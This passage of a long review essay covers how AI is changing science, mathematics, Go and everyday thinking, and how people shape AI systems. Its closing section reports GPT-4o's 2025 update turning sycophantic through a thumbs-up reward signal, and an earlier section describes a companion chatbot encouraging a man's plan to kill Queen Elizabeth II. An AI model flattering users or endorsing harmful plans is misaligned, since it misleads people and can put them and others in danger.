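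But about a thousand words are a tiny part of the vocabulary of science, and most of the broader measures carried on as before. Lexical diversity, the share of different words in each stretch of fifty, showed no significant break in any discipline. Computer science papers had been growing more alike in topic since 2015, and that trend slowed slightly after 2022. Biomedical papers seemed to converge faster after 2022, but no significant break remained once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about licences, data and contributors. A standard seven-section layout spread among computer science papers in line with its earlier trend, from 1 per cent of papers to 19 per cent over the decade.

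This study is evidence against the view that AI has already remade scientific writing, because several of the trends that people blame on chatbots began before chatbots. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result, despite its title. In arXiv abstracts, an index built from dashes and three words that AI favours rose sharply from 2023, and the most common words began to change rank faster from year to year. The overall statistics of vocabulary moved only a little, towards more variety.

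The main weakness of Bekkerman and colleagues' study is that each series has only eleven points, three of them after 2022. In physics, lexical diversity rose more than four times as fast after 2022 as before, but this did not count as a break because the p-value of 0.013 was above the 0.01 threshold. So "no detectable break" sometimes means it is too early to tell. The data also stop in 2025.

One of their clearest exceptions is the number of papers. Computer science papers from Asia had been increasing by about 1,030 a year, and after 2022 they increased by about 4,540 a year. In North America, the yearly increase rose from about 1,200 to 3,500. Part of this is surely a boom in research about AI, and Kusumegi and colleagues excluded such research from their own estimate for that reason. Still, the simple explanation holds up rather well up to 2025, because the text of papers mostly followed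 its earlier trend even though their number did not.

### Institutions

Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the archive's announcement of its new rules. They roughly doubled over the first eight years, then again over the next two. Staff and the volunteer moderators who screen papers also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

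Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, with at most three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap. She explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so moderators needed to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it. When writing sped up, arXiv had to set an explicit limit. It had already tried narrower rules. Gault (2026) recounts that arXiv had closed its computer science section to most review articles and position papers, required new authors to find an established author to endorse them, and threatened a one-year ban for submitting careless AI text.

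The cap applies only to the author who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, the first month of the cap. One month of data can't show whether the total would have been higher without it. Avasthi (2026) objects in principle that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how many hours volunteers can spare, and that a scientist with automated tools may have more than two genuine results a month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of the volunteers' time, which delayed everyone else's papers by days or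 weeks.

So far, "AI raised output" explains nearly everything, and co-production adds little beyond the point about the unwritten rule. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is a harder case. It received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions rose by 50 per cent at one sister conference, by 66 per cent at another, and from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The 99-member programme committee therefore limited each author to five submissions and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 in total, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions.

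The committee also ended anonymous submission, made every submitted paper public and required a video in which an author explains the work. A quota alone would have dealt with volume, but the committee says it requires the video because a conference is also where researchers meet to learn about new developments, and it fails at that if speakers can't answer basic questions about their own papers. An archive doesn't have this problem because nobody has to present a preprint. The two institutions responded to the same flood of papers with different rules because they serve different purposes.

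The two sets of rules could also conflict. In its *Call for Papers*, STOC told authors to post each submission on arXiv before the deadline of 2 November, which would have been awkward for anyone submitting five solo papers under a cap of two a month. In the committee's later explanation, the organisers post the papers instead. The committee doesn't mention the cap there, so any link between the cap and this change is a guess.

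### Identities and discourse

STOC now requires a listed human author to present each paper on camera for twenty to thirty minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but not to do the presenting. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but if they do, they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

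That last rule would have made little sense when writing a proof was good evidence of understanding it. The committee says that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The same difficulty arises in hiring. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reported in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty had urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, together with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Under this proposal, the later papers, unlike the earlier ones, are not enough to show that their author understands the work.

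Economists would call this the loss of a signal, and Kusumegi and colleagues have evidence for it. Among papers written without an LLM, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue. Among LLM-assisted papers, the relationship reversed. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same pattern. Publication is a rough measure of quality, but its agreement with the referees' scores makes the finding more credible.

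The signalling account explains most of this without Jasanoff. It explains why a committee would look for new evidence of understanding, but not why the committee wants understanding in the first place. If only true theorems mattered, a correct proof would be just as good from an author who didn't understand it. Jasanoff's question about identities helps here because it draws attention to what theorists think an author is. They evidently expect an author to be able to say why a problem matters and what to try next, but they seldom needed to state this when the paper itself was taken as evidence of that ability.

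Kusumegi and colleagues also warn that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely on the author's reputation and university instead, which would undo some of the benefit of AI to researchers who write English as a second language. STOC has just gone back to showing reviewers the authors' names and affiliations. Its reasons are sensible (authors should stand behind their work, and conflicts of interest are easier to avoid), but the change carries the same risk.

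The vocabulary is changing along with the rules. STOC suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if only to say that the authors used no AI. Experimental scientists have long had to describe their methods, but mathematicians have not had to explain how they found a proof. The phrase brings this obligation from laboratory science into their field. It is a fair but small example of what Jasanoff means by discourse, and it may not last.

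Roles within research teams may also be shifting. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) analyzes the contribution statements of 117,211 *PLOS ONE* articles, which sort each person's work into fourteen standard roles. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, fewer people took part in each task, especially in devising, carrying out and writing up the research, and each person did a narrower range of tasks. The change was concentrated in newly formed teams, while teams whose members had all worked together before mostly kept their old arrangements.

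*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5 per cent of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4 per cent in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. Those whose papers looked most AI-assisted were already more likely to enter new fields before 2023, so AI did not create the difference, although the gap widened afterwards.

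These two papers measure something different from what Bekkerman and colleagues measured, so the findings don't contradict each other. Individual scientists can range more widely while the literature as a whole stays just as varied. Neither study shows that LLMs caused the changes. If they did, LLMs have changed research practice in ways that a study of finished texts would miss.

### Representations

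A proof explains why a theorem is true, and for most of history people have written proofs for other people to read. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so exactly that a small program, the kernel, can check each step against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, and that nobody has added an extra assumption.

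On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it was 17 million lines of Lean long. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, as described in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person reading one line a second, without sleep, would have needed more than six months to read it. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks.

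Mathematicians used to accept a major proof after specialists had read it and more or less understood it, which could take years. In this case, they knew that the theorem was true before anyone could have read the argument. In the same month, STOC authors were recording videos to show that they understood their own arguments. Mathematicians once relied on the same document for both truth and understanding, and they now have separate procedures for establishing each. This is the strongest finding from the four sites, and counting papers would not have revealed it, because the case involves only one theorem.

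Lean has not replaced the written proof. STOC still asks for proofs that let a reader verify the claims, and its committee gives substantial weight to clear exposition. AI also did not introduce machine checking to mathematics. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked Lean users to check one of his theorems because he was not quite sure of the proof, and they finished in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

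### How proof libraries shaped what AI became good at

Mathematicians also influenced AI systems. Since 2017, volunteers have been building Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, mostly because they wanted to see mathematics written in that form. It turned out to be useful to AI developers because it contained many correct proofs for their systems to learn from, and Lean's kernel could check any new proof attempt without a human grader.

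Developers had already tried this with an older system, Metamath. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a language model on Metamath's library and had it search for new proofs. Proofs that passed the checker could be used to train the model further. The library's maintainers adopted some that were shorter than the human versions, so a model trained on people's proofs added to the library that people and later models would use.

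Google DeepMind did the same on a much larger scale with AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). One model translated ordinary mathematics problems into millions of Lean statements. Another tried to prove or disprove them, and training made it more likely to repeat the steps that had led to a proof Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems.

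This training signal is far better than viewing time, because a prover scores well only by proving the statement it was given. It can still fail if the statement was mistranslated, since a correct proof of the wrong statement earns full marks. Developers could not build a comparable signal for history or philosophy, because no program can check whether an essay is right. The signal partly explains why AI advanced so quickly in mathematics, but developers also train on checkable problems that don't involve Lean. It is hard to tell from outside Anthropic how much Lean contributed to Claude's mathematical ability.

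Mathematicians therefore helped to decide what AI became good at, largely without meaning to, and AI is now changing what they accept as settled. This is coevolution as Pedreschi and colleagues use the term. Jasanoff's stronger claim doesn't fit Mathlib's early years, when volunteers were building it for their own reasons and language models could prove little. It is more plausible for the years since, as AI developers now pay for formal mathematics and mathematicians use the developers' models to write it.

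## Tools as parts of human thinking

Sociologists can explain why a mathematics conference now asks its authors for videos, but they have less to say about how working with Lean or Claude every day affects a mathematician's thinking. Some cognitive scientists think that a tool can be part of a person's thinking while she uses it. Others stress that learning to use a tool changes how she thinks, even when she is no longer using it. These views are compatible, since a single tool could do both.

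### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to rotate a shape in their heads but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen with a button, and they press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shape, it would seem to be part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their rule, now called the parity principle, is that a process outside the head counts as part of thinking if it would have counted inside the head. Actor-network theory also ignores the boundary of the skin, but only as a way of describing events, whereas Clark and Chalmers are making a claim about minds.

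They then extend the claim from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. The argument runs:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was stored in her memory, ready to guide what she did.
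2. The entry in Otto's notebook was also stored and ready to guide what he did.
3. What makes stored information a belief is this role. Being inside the skull cannot matter just by itself, since that is the point in dispute.
4. The other differences are shallow. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could get drunk.
5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and his belief was partly on paper.

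The usual objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers that nobody says Inga first believes that the address is in her memory. Clark thinks Otto uses his notebook so habitually that a belief about where the address is stored explains nothing in his case either.

Clark and Chalmers did not want to count everything a person can look up as one of her beliefs. They list four features of Otto's case: he seldom acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. In Clark's later version, the resource has to be reliably available, easy to use and trusted about as much as memory. He thought Google on a phone would fail the trust condition.

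Other people can sometimes count as part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold some of a customer's beliefs about which meals she likes, and perhaps even part of her desire. The same reasoning seems to go too far when applied to Ruth's profile at the music service. It implies that part of her taste might be in the profile, and that an engineer who edited the profile would be changing what she wants. But when Ruth plays a recommended track and finds it dull, her profile is inaccurate, and her taste is still her own.

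### Whether using a thing makes it part of the mind

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that a thing is part of a process because it interacts closely with that process. In his 2010 blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, Aizawa repeats an example from their earlier work. The heart pumps blood through the kidneys and so affects how they filter it, but the filtering happens only in the kidneys.

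Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", a way to decide what counts as thinking. They propose that thinking involves symbols whose meaning does not come from convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street because people agreed on how to write English, while Inga's brain cells have their meaning without any such agreement. They also argue that human memory follows its own laws. For instance, people remember the first and last items on a list best, and there is no reason to expect that of notebooks. They accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the brain, but deny that human minds do. They also admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

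In his reply to them, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributes much of the disagreement to misunderstanding. He finds it almost unintelligible to ask whether a pencil or a single neuron is cognitive on its own. Aizawa answers that their original argument was about processes rather than objects, and that it makes sense to call the left half of the brain cognitive. On conventional meaning, Clark imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their heads and read them when necessary. He thinks we would surely call that memory, although the words get their meaning from convention.

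The charge of fallacy does not quite fit the argument about Otto. The argument is that the notebook has the same status as memory because it does the same job, and the conditions about trust and access are meant to ensure that the job really is the same, whereas the heart does not do the kidney's job. Adams and Aizawa have a better objection to the third step, where they deny that doing the same job is enough for having the same status. Neither side has a theory of thinking that the other must accept, so the dispute has mostly not moved past this step.

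Adams and Aizawa argued that brains and consumer electronics process information differently. As part of their evidence, they pointed out that the devices of the time could not use language, recognise faces in varied conditions or drive a car. Software now does all three, so that evidence is out of date. Software may still do these things differently from the brain, but showing this requires comparing how each works.

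Much of what matters about influence is the same on either view. If somebody changes the entry in Otto's notebook to 51st Street, Otto goes to the wrong street. But the two sides would judge the act differently. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On Adams and Aizawa's view, the culprit has given false information to a man who trusts his notes, which is still wrong.

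### A chatbot in place of the notebook

Suppose Otto replaces the notebook with a chatbot on his phone. It is always with him and easy to use, so it passes the tests of availability and access. But the notebook contained the address before he opened it, whereas a chatbot composes its reply when he asks. If he asks on Monday whether to sell his flat, it may recommend selling, and if he asks again on Tuesday, it may recommend keeping it. Nothing then determines whether he believed on Sunday that he should sell. This counts against saying that the chatbot stores Otto's beliefs. The chatbot can still be part of his thinking, as the Tetris button is, and if it keeps a file of facts he has told it, that file is much like the notebook.

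Trust is a harder test, because chatbots make mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that Otto does not check his notebook, while anyone using an LLM well checks its answers. It concludes that a well-used LLM is "consulted, not extended", and prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term "AI extenders", which does not require automatic endorsement. Under the original condition, which does require it, a careless user may extend her mind with a chatbot while a careful one does not. This is odd but not contradictory, because Clark and Chalmers were asking what belongs to a mind, not what is good for it, and human memory is unreliable too.

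Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, distinguish a user's trust in a chatbot from the trustworthiness of its answers. Fluent conversation and the use of "I" can raise trust without making the answers better. In March 2023, one of the researchers asked ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted and got 1802, while Google gave 1503. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but users still have to know which answers need checking, and they get little practice at this when a system is nearly always right.

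According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argued in a 2025 paper that generative AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind. He also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading a person's own. This seems to conflict with his earlier condition for an extended mind, that people do not usually scrutinise what they retrieve. Perhaps a person can satisfy both by first deciding carefully what to leave to the system, then relying on it without checking every answer. *Doom Researching* suggests that a researcher delegate tasks such as converting units or finding a reference. If she reads the system's summary instead of the papers, she finishes the task but learns little about them.

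Some philosophers would drop the pass-or-fail test. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, treats the integration of a tool into thinking as a matter of degree, which depends on factors such as how much a person trusts the tool, how long she has used it and how far it is personalised. Otto's notebook is near the high end of this scale, and a tourist's metro map is near the low end. The tool also doesn't have to work like a brain. Actors at the Globe Theatre kept track of an enormous number of parts by using props, plot diagrams and the stage itself, none of which resembles memory.

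Osler worries more that a chatbot, unlike a notebook, is also a conversation partner, so its agreement can feel like confirmation from someone else. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it encouraged him by saying the plan was viable. He went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He was already suffering from delusions, and it is unknown what he would have done without the chatbot.

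It may also matter who starts the exchange. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected an LLM to a store of nearly a million words of Clark's writings and asked whether the model had an extended mind like Otto's. They decided that it did not, because a separate app looked up the relevant passages and passed them to the model, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself. Applied to people, the same test would separate a chatbot that someone chooses to consult from a video feed that starts playing before they have chosen anything.

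### Reading, and other tools that change their users

Learning to use a tool can change a person's brain. Otto loses the address if he loses his notebook, but someone who has learned to read keeps the resulting changes in her brain even when she has no books with her. Clark and Chalmers allow for such changes when they write that children's brains develop in ways that complement the tools and language around them, but other researchers have studied the changes more closely.

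Literacy is the best case because human brains can hardly have evolved for it. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently few people could read. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. The participants saw writing, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and listened to speech. In better readers, writing produced a stronger response in an area on the underside of the left half of the brain. Their visual responses were also stronger more generally, including in V1, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and speech could activate areas concerned with spelling. However, faces produced a slightly weaker response in the area that responded to writing.

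Most of these changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults, which makes it less likely that the changes just reflect a better childhood. Although the study compared people whose lives differed in many ways, and ten is a small group, it is good evidence that a cultural invention can alter how a brain processes sights and sounds unrelated to books.

Language may both change the mind lastingly and help it in the moment. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a lasting change in babies, who at six months can hear differences between speech sounds that they can no longer hear at twelve months. Russian speakers, who have separate words for two kinds of blue, can tell those blues apart faster, but they lose the advantage when another verbal task keeps them busy. In that case language seems to help at the moment of use, much as the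 Tetris button does.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes bases a general theory on the example of reading. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that children also learn to imitate, use language and understand other minds from the people around them. In her account, genes provide a powerful general ability to learn and an interest in faces and voices, while culture supplies both knowledge and the mental processes that work on it. Many psychologists think that genes contribute much more than this, especially to language, and some experiments suggested that babies understand false beliefs long before anyone could have taught them. Other laboratories have had trouble repeating several of those experiments, which weakens this evidence against Heyes's theory but does not show that the theory is right.

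If she is right, children who learn to write and argue with chatbots might think differently, not just hold different opinions. It is too early to know, because the children who learned to write with ChatGPT haven't grown up yet. Dehaene's research on people who learned to read as adults suggests that adults could change too.

### Machine culture and the game of Go

Researchers in cultural evolution explain how such skills spread through a population. People do things in different ways (variation), learn from each other (transmission), and copy some ways more than others (selection). A small preference in copying can have a large effect. Let $p$ be the share of players who use a certain opening, and suppose others copy it $1+s$ times as readily as the alternative. After one round of copying, its share is

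$$p' = \frac{p(1+s)}{1+ps}$$

With $p=0.1$ and $s=0.5$, the opening goes from 10 per cent of players to 86 per cent in ten rounds.

*Machine culture* (Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI now takes part in the variation, transmission and selection of culture. It adds variation by producing game strategies, pictures and scientific results. Chatbots transmit culture when people learn from them as they would from a teacher, and in experiments people have picked up a program's biases as well as its knowledge. Recommender systems affect selection by influencing what people see and copy.

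The board game Go is the clearest example. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Later versions often invaded a corner early in the game by playing on a point that teachers had told students to leave until later, and professionals adopted the move. They studied the programs' games, then trained with similar programs that estimated each player's chance of winning after every move.

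In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to compare the chance of winning after each actual move with the chance after the program's own choice, generating about 10,000 alternative patterns of play for each move. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

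Professionals are not allowed to consult a program during an official game, so the players themselves improved. In this respect AI has been more like literacy than like Otto's notebook. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) insist in *Technohybridism* that researchers separate changes due to machines from those that would have happened anyway. The decades of earlier games help by providing a baseline, and it is hard to think of anything else that would have changed professional play so much at that time.

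The quality score comes from the same kind of program that the players study, so it favours players who imitate these programs. This is a minor concern in Go, because the programs beat every human player and the rules decide who has won. It would matter more in music or prose, where no rules decide which work is better. The study also measures novelty against past games, so it doesn't show whether professionals now play more like each other. Their goal is still to win, but their practice has changed, including what they teach students about the corner.

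The tool may still have drawbacks for the people who learn from it. In an online discussion of AI and Go, ashe vazquez nunez counts personal notes and flashcards as part of an extended mind but thinks Go programs are meaningfully different. One plausible difference is that people's notes contain what they once understood, whereas a player can memorise a program's move without knowing why it works.

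### Large models as cultural and social technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025), in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to treat the models mainly as intelligent agents. A market reduces what millions of buyers and sellers know to a price, a bureaucracy reduces people's lives to categories on a form, and an LLM does something similar with text. Each loses information in the process and has changed who holds power.

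Brinkmann and colleagues see machines as a new source of culture, whereas Farrell and colleagues see models chiefly as a new way for people to learn from people. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that trained without any human games, fits the first account better, but it is a poor objection to the second, which concerns models trained on what people have produced. A better objection is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, and that Lean's community certified, because nobody had such a proof for the model to pass on. Farrell and colleagues could fairly reply that a market also arrives at prices that no trader knew beforehand, but they would then be accepting that a cultural technology can produce something new as well as pass on what people already have.

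### Who controls the tool

These accounts give sociologists something to measure in individual people. Sociologists can show how a company came to sell viewers' attention, but finding out whether the viewers themselves have changed requires testing what they can do without the app, how often they verify what it tells them, and whether people who grew up with it differ from those who did not.

Otto owns his notebook and wrote everything in it. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* observes that people who rely on phones extend their minds into things that others own, monitor and partly manipulate for their own interests. The original conditions do not mention who controls the tool, so a chatbot could be available, easy to use and completely trusted even though its maker trained it to keep Otto subscribing. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) proposes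 maintainability as a further condition of trust. Otto can correct a wrong address in his notebook, but he cannot repair a chatbot after its maker has changed it.

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) concludes that if a chatbot is part of how someone thinks, she will experience restrictions on it as restrictions on her thinking, and she is often the only person with the evidence to say whether it helps or harms her. She certainly knows best what she uses it for, but she may find it hard to notice that she has slowly lost a skill or that the chatbot flatters her. The company that holds the records of her conversations may have a reason not to look for these problems.

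Neither Heyes nor Clark and Chalmers set out to explain who should decide such things. Farrell and colleagues come closer because they treat institutions as part of the technology's history. People built the institutions around print, such as editors, libraries and copyright law, over centuries, and someone would have to do the same for chatbots.

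## How people shape AI systems

Many of the people whose behaviour, ratings or writing changed an AI system don't know they changed it. Readers, by contrast, can complain to an editor or a librarian because they know who made the decision.

### Steering a recommender

Everyone who uses a recommender system helps to train it. On a music service, one listener's choices greatly affect what the system plays her but have almost no effect on what it learns about listeners in general. The company has far more influence than any user because it decides what the system learns from.

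Many users know something about how algorithms respond to their behaviour, and act on it. The media scholar Taina Bucher interviewed Facebook users for *The algorithmic imaginary* (2017) and found that some timed and worded their posts to suit what they thought the algorithm favoured. Ignacio Siles and colleagues (2020) found two theories among Spotify users in Costa Rica. Some pictured Spotify as a social being that watched them to recommend music, while others pictured a machine they could train. Even a wrong theory can affect the system, because the system learns from what people do as a result.

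The anthropologist Nick Seaver studied the engineers who build music recommenders. In *Captivating Algorithms* (2019), he compared their systems to traps, which work only if the trapper understands how the animal behaves. The engineers had come to judge their work largely by whether users stayed.

Interviews can't show how much behaviour people change in order to steer a system. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with an experiment. They distinguish a naive listener, who responds to each song in whatever way is most enjoyable at the time, from a strategic one, who also considers what the app will play next:

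$$\text{naive: } \max_{B_t} U(Z_t,B_t) \qquad\qquad \text{strategic: } \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t,B_t)\Big]$$

Here $Z_t$ is the song, $B_t$ is what the listener does with it, $U$ is her enjoyment, $T$ is the number of songs, and $\pi$ is her rule for responding. The strategic listener's best rule depends on how she thinks the algorithm works. Unlike a naive listener, she should behave differently if she learns something new about the algorithm or learns that it will choose music for her later.

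The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. They told half that the player would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about the public's taste. After a five-minute warm-up, they told some participants that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told the rest nothing. The songs came in random order throughout, so any difference between the groups was due to what they had heard about the algorithm.

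On average, people who had heard about likes gave a like or dislike to 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who had heard about listening time. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more within the first five seconds. They apparently gave up some listening to provide the algorithm with more information.

Some participants may have pressed the buttons just to please the experimenters, but that is a poor explanation for why expecting recommendations also affected people who had been told nothing about which actions counted. It is harder to explain why people expecting recommendations did not respond more strongly to the news about likes, although they had more reason to. Cen and colleagues suggest that these participants were relying on habits from services such as Spotify.

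In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants said they steered algorithms in everyday life. The figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied widely between runs. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear more punk.

The experiment shows that people try to steer a recommender, but it doesn't show whether they succeed. It also makes Ruth's listening log harder to interpret. She might have played some jazz she didn't enjoy in the hope of getting better jazz, and a company that counted those plays as enjoyment would recommend more of the jazz she didn't like.

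### Paid raters, written rules and law

Paid raters know that they are training a model, but have little say in what it should become. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that about forty contractors wrote and ranked answers to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors agreed on rankings about 73 per cent of the time. They followed the researchers' instructions and worked mostly on requests from customers, so contractors, researchers and customers all influenced the model.

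In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced some of the human raters with a model, in a method called constitutional AI. The model compares two answers against written principles, and developers use its choices to train the chatbot to avoid harmful replies. This shifts influence from the raters to the people who write the principles, mostly company employees. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. The participants knew they were writing rules for an AI system, which few members of the public have done, but Anthropic still decided whether to use the rules in its products.

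OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It is public, so users can at least point out when a model breaks a rule, but it doesn't show how much weight each rule has in training.

Regulators can change a system without helping to build it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month, then restored it with a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. Users benefit only if they find and choose that version. Voters have some slow, indirect influence over such laws.

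### The case of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During that time, users once changed its character unintentionally and later campaigned to keep it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made its model flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals when it trains a model, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited flattery.

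Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If thumbs have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the totals are $8-3w$ for the frank answer and $6+3w$ for the flattering one. The flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds one third, even though nobody asked for flattery and the ratings haven't changed.

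Users who pressed the feedback button were presumably judging one reply, unaware that they were helping to shape the manner of a system that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. Before the update's release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, even though its Model Spec already discouraged flattery. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and has since called the release the wrong decision.

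On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. The protesters wanted GPT-4o as it had been that summer, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user says the older model was "like a friend of my heart".

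Lai explains the protest with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice: unhappy customers can leave, or stay and complain. People who thought their companion existed only inside GPT-4o could not take it to another company, so they complained. Lai also argues that the forced removal of choice turned private grief into a campaign about rights, but the evidence for this is limited. Posts that explicitly mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights about twice as often as the others, but the whole difference comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced", about 16 of which also mentioned rights. The posts studied also came from only 381 accounts.

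Wu's collection is larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or the relationship, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only 2 per cent were mainly about alternatives. These percentages are approximate because Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes the complaint that the newer models were colder, and suggests reading the protest as grief rather than a judgement about lost ability. But people can grieve for a chatbot and also be right that its replacement is worse for their work.

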